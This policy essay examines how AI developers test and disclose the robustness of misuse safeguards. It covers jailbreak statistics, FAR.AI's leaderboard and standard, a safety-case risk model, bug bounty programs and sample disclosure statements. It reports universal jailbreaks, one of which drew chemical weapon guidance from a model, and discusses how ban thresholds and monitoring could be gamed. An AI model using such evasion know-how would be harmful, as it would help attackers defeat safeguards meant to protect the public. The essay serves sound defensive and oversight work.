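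FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". This is a slight overstatement, because a poorly protected model that can't do the task is no use to an attacker. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's safeguards pushed the researcher to weaker models, which gave much less help than Anthropic's best models could have. That benefited the public, but the benefit would have been much smaller if the researcher had found an unprotected model as good as Anthropic's best.

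### Two opposite errors

An admitted weakness does not prove danger, though people often treat it as proof. In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) drew its headline from tests in which two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons and other serious crimes. Those results deserved attention, but they came from new tests in particular settings where the model controlled a computer, and they did not show that anyone had obtained useful help. In the same assessment, Anthropic rated the overall risk as low but not negligible. That rating doesn't establish the risk of misuse either, because the assessment was mostly about models acting harmfully without a malicious user.

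Readers can make the same mistake with risk factors. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* points out that the warnings do not establish that Anthropic's public models have already caused the catastrophes described. If readers treat every admission as evidence of danger, a company can look safer by testing or publishing less.

People just as often treat a clean test as proof of safety. When Zhu and colleagues ran their jailbreaks against Anthropic's biology classifier, most of them almost never got through, a few often did, and one nearly always did. A tester whose collection lacked the jailbreaks that often worked would have reported an excellent result for the same classifier.

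*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) overstates both the danger and the protection that Anthropic described. Its headline refers to attempts to build biological weapons, but Anthropic did not claim that the scientists were trying to build them. The article also says that Fable 5 rejects dual-use biology questions "entirely", when Anthropic had said only that it restricts a wide range of them.

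CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* is more careful about intent but applies a caveat to the wrong evidence. It reports Anthropic as saying that the five cases cannot show that anyone would use the models' abilities to make a weapon. Anthropic wrote this about laboratory evaluations and offered the cases as the real-world evidence that such evaluations cannot provide.

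Readers who trust a report of no successful jailbreaks and worry about a report of a few can misjudge which model has stronger evidence of robustness. Suppose one developer reports that 100 independent attempts to jailbreak its model all failed, and another reports two successes in 100,000 attempts by equally skilled testers. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3% for the first model and about 0.006% for the second. The first model may still be more robust, but its developer has provided much weaker evidence.

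## What a useful disclosure would contain

Readers can compare two developers' safeguards only if both publish how many attempts the testers made, how skilled the testers were and what counted as a success. Developers still choose most of these details themselves, which is why the system cards for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were hard to compare. Several groups have proposed common rules.

### Proposals for common rules

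The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks a developer to first state what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. A usage policy that forbids cyberattacks is only a rule for users, so the developer also has to require that its safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The developer then describes its safeguards, documents the evidence that they work, plans regular retests and argues that all this is enough to meet the requirement. The institute wants third parties to gather or review the evidence, and sees value in a redacted public version.

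These steps would produce an orderly report, but they set no minimum level of protection. A developer could follow every step and still have weak safeguards if it required them to stop only careless amateurs.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, does set a minimum level of protection. Under Timm and colleagues' definition, a model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of certain common jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The jailbreaks are those in the toolkit behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. Other developers have publicly described the defenses their products already use against these jailbreaks, so a company whose model fails cannot claim that no one knows how to defend against them better.

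Passing proves much less. Timm and colleagues say that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, partly because they left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Because the standard uses the word "reliably," a model may also pass despite being vulnerable to techniques that fall just short of the leaderboard's 75% threshold. FAR.AI intends to revise the standard as attacks and defenses improve, so a claim to meet it means little without a version number and a date.

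A report from the research organization GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, since safeguards can differ between platforms. A single result for the whole model would not have shown that Anthropic's biology filters were off on the contractor platforms. The report also recommends that developers publish false-positive rates and say how they will tighten their requirements as models give more help with biological weapons.

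Outside testers can provide some of this information without waiting for developers to agree. FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker both compare several companies' models, and Scale Labs keeps some of its test prompts private to keep them out of training data. But these testers cannot see how long a company took to repair a jailbreak, or how many accounts had used it by then. Some also have AI developers as customers. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, and FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release. These relationships don't show bias, but a disclosure should include who paid the testers.

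### A safety case for safeguards

None of these proposals connects a tester's hours to the chance of a disaster. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to do so. Three of the six authors work at UK AISI. Their hypothetical developer has to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, and it gathers the evidence in four steps:

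1. Experts on a particular threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how much time they spend for each additional answer.
3. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds to their recorded time. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
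4. A mathematical model converts the time into risk.

Suppose attackers make a attempts a year and each success does damage D. Let f(t) describe how attackers are distributed by the time t they are willing to invest, and let p(t) be the probability that an attempt of that length succeeds. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce this difference by slowing attackers down. If an attacker would make Q requests a day and needs time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then

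p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

Suppose a weapons project needs 90 answers from a model, which an attacker could collect in 30 days at three a day if there were no safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days in total. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in 20 would persist for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who get all the answers by 90%, even though a jailbreak exists for every request.

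This is a more precise form of the argument that safeguards can be good enough without being unbreakable, and it gives the developer a deadline for responding when they fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the annual risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. They describe the one-month figure as arbitrary.

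The model's inputs are its weak point, because nobody has good data on how many people attempt such projects or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in their example is expert judgment. The model covers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, so it doesn't apply to a state-sponsored group like the one that used Claude Code. A one-month deadline is also useless if a single answer, such as a working exploit, enables the damage within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats for future work.

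The method is therefore much better suited to the risk of an amateur making a biological weapon than to the risk of a cyberattack. Even for biological weapons, its main benefit may be that it exposes the assumptions. A critic who thinks attackers are more persistent than the developer assumed can change that number and see whether the developer's conclusion still holds.

### How outsiders report a jailbreak

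A safety case needs new evidence after launch, when far more people start looking for jailbreaks. Much of that evidence has to come from outsiders, and where they can report it depends on the company and the kind of harm.

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that most leading developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. This is largely true of public programs. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude jailbreaks in a user's own session. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company's newer AI program excludes jailbreaks too, although Google encourages researchers to report them elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) also excluded jailbreaks when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. The claim about Meta and SpaceXAI relies on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own account.

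The claim would be too strong if it included private programs. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary program of the same kind into an ongoing one and doubled the top reward.

| Program | Jailbreaks covered | Who can report | Payment | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing on timing with Anthropic |
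| Anthropic, biology | Universal | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | $50,000, or less for partial success | Not under the standard agreement |
| OpenAI, public safety program | Generally none | Researchers who apply | None for ordinary jailbreaks | Not applicable |
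| Google, AI rewards | None | Users can send feedback through the product | None for jailbreaks | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | None | Anyone can write to a safety email address | None for jailbreaks | Not applicable |

According to AI Frontiers, Google excludes such problems because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. That may justify not paying a bounty for each one, but a company can accept a report without promising a reward or a quick repair. Google's alternatives are a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither lets a user explain the technique behind a bad answer, which the company would need to know if the same technique worked on many other requests.

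It makes sense for the private programs to keep a jailbreak secret until the developer has repaired it, especially in biology, but secrecy after the repair mostly prevents the public from learning that the safeguard failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the programs' agreements don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's cyber program explicitly allows such warnings, but it pays nothing, so a skilled researcher has less reason to spend weeks on it, and a dishonest one may sell the jailbreak elsewhere.

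A program's rules also determine what its results mean. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its top prize for a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. A prompt that got only four answers, or got all five but triggered moderation, would not have qualified. If OpenAI announced that nobody had won the top prize, readers would need to know how many people had earned the smaller awards.

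A developer that receives no reports of jailbreaks doesn't know what to disclose. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If nobody read the email, the company could honestly have stated that it knew of no universal jailbreak. It also could not have measured how long a repair took, or known whether few people had sent reports or nobody had read them. A disclosure should therefore say how outsiders can report a jailbreak, how many did so and how many reports the company confirmed.

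Clymer and colleagues propose that developers go further and buy jailbreaks on the black market once the price falls to what a novice might pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse, modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. It would also publish figures on the frequency, severity and repair time of each model's jailbreaks.

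In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports of AI flaws to the existing center, though developers don't have to cooperate. A full clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need better security than most nonprofits have.

### Objections to saying more

Attackers read disclosures too. FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find. That figure helps a hospital choosing a model more than it helps a criminal. The criminal can use it to decide where to start, but could learn much the same by trying several models for an afternoon, a test the hospital probably won't run.

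Publishing jailbreak techniques is more dangerous than publishing test results. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and gave developers the full version before release. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request the full version. Developers can similarly publish hours, definitions, counts and repair times while withholding the prompts.

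Whether to publish the number of blocked requests that leads to a ban is harder to decide. Readers need the number to judge the monitoring, but attackers could use it to stay just under the limit. A reasonable compromise is to publish how long undercover testers lasted before being banned and give the exact rule only to government testers.

A company may also expect disclosure to hurt it. If it tests thoroughly, it will find more jailbreaks than a competitor that barely tests, and an honest count will make it look worse. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer that takes this warning seriously has a reason to leave reports unanswered. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is weaker evidence that companies are punished for candor than it may seem, because officials acted on Amazon's report and complained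 about Anthropic's response to it. Still, other developers could easily conclude that they are safer when fewer people know about a jailbreak.

The best reply is to reduce what developers gain by staying silent. Outside tests already do this to some extent, since FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with only ordinary paid access and published the count without the techniques. If every developer had to fill in the same form, the frank ones would stand out less. Governments could also announce that they will judge a jailbreak by its severity and how quickly the developer repairs it, and that they will treat concealed jailbreaks more harshly than reported ones. This would not protect a company that reports a dangerous jailbreak it cannot repair, and no disclosure policy should.

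A company with weak safeguards could also use the claim that jailbreaks are inevitable as an excuse, quoting Anthropic and OpenAI to argue that stronger safeguards would be pointless. "No safeguard is perfect" is as true of Fable 5, which FAR.AI failed to break, as of Grok 4.5, which it broke for $58. Even if every model has a jailbreak, developers still have a great deal of control over how much it costs to find, how much it unlocks and how long it works.

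FAR.AI calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is fair for the common attacks in the Minimal Standard, though Timm and colleagues note that the strongest developers needed more than a year of work to resist them. It is too strong for the best attackers, who keep finding ways through the most expensive safeguards. A developer that calls jailbreaks inevitable should say in the same paragraph whether its model stops the attacks that competitors' models already stop.

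### One sentence, rewritten

Readers can't compare or check a disclosure like "Our safeguards may be circumvented." The statement below shows what a developer could write instead about biological misuse. Its model, dates and figures are all invented.

> From March 2 to April 24, we paid twelve outside specialists to attack the biological safeguards of Model X, version 3, through our website and API. They spent 1,900 hours and had the same access as customers, except that we replaced any account we banned. We counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 15 of 20 questions that the testers had not seen while developing it. Outside biologists judged whether each answer was about as useful as one from the model without safeguards. The best downloadable model answered 6 of the 20 questions equally well. The testers found two universal jailbreaks, the quicker of which took 41 hours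 of work and nine accounts. We blocked one after 3 days and the other after 11. The testers then spent 300 hours on the repaired version and found no more. In June, after launch, a user reported a third, which four other accounts had already used. We blocked it after 6 days, and from the third day after the report until the repair, we limited biology requests to vetted users. We expect people to find more, and we cannot rule out from the retest that similar specialists would find one for every 100 hours of work. When undercover testers used a known jailbreak, we took 2 to 9 days to notice, and the last tester we caught had answers to 13 of the 20 questions. We do not know how many real users we have missed. If we confirm a universal jailbreak and cannot block it within 72 hours, we will limit biology requests to vetted users. If anyone can still use it after seven days, we will withdraw the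 model.

The figure of 100 hours is the same 95% bound as for failed attempts (3/n), applied to 300 hours without a find.

Outsiders could prove much of this statement wrong. If an independent tester found a universal jailbreak in 20 minutes, readers would have reason to doubt the retest. If the developer confirmed a jailbreak and still left biology requests open to everyone on the fourth day, anyone could see that it had broken its promise. The statement also lets readers dispute the developer's judgment without first having to establish what happened. Someone who thinks 13 answers are too many can argue for faster monitoring or a tighter limit on access.

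### Which readers need which parts

Developers can publish the whole statement in the system card, because none of it explains how to get past a safeguard. Officials need enough additional detail to repeat the tests, and investors need to know what a failure would cost the company.

| Part of the statement | System card | Confidential report to government | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test effort | Hours, dates, version, access and who paid | Also the testers' names and full logs | Only if the company uses the tests to claim that it is safe |
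| Definition of success | The threshold and who graded the answers | Also the questions and the answers | One sentence, if the company reports a result |
| Known breaks | Number, breadth and what they added to other tools | Also the prompts, the layers that failed and any jailbreak still open | Those that matter to investors, described as past events |
| Time to fix | Days for each universal jailbreak | Also what each repair changed, so that officials can test it | Delays that led to lost sales or government action |
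| Residual risk | The estimate and its uncertainty | Also the calculation, the rules for bans and suspected misuse | The likely effect on revenue, lawsuits and regulation |
| Trigger for withdrawal | In full | Also whom to call and what evidence will decide | In full, with the cost of a withdrawal |

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it promised to quickly notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to provide the resulting new safeguards for independent testing, which covers part of the middle column. The promise would be easier to check if the company had defined "significant" and "quickly" in advance.

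For the prospectus, the fictional developer could write the following, again with invented figures:

> Testers and a user have found three universal jailbreaks of Model X's biological safeguards. We have blocked all three and expect people to find more. In June, one of them led us to limit biology requests for three days. If we cannot block a future jailbreak within seven days, we will withdraw the model. Model X earned $3.8 billion last year, 38% of our revenue, so withdrawing it would cost us about $73 million a week.

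A serious jailbreak that is still open on the day of filing would put the three documents in conflict. The company should give the government the technique at once, but it can wait to describe it in the system card until the jailbreak is blocked. Leaving the jailbreak out of the prospectus could mislead investors, but announcing it would encourage attackers to look for it. The safest course is to postpone the offering until the jailbreak is blocked. If the company won't wait, it should at least tell investors that a serious jailbreak is open and what a withdrawal would cost, without saying how the jailbreak works.
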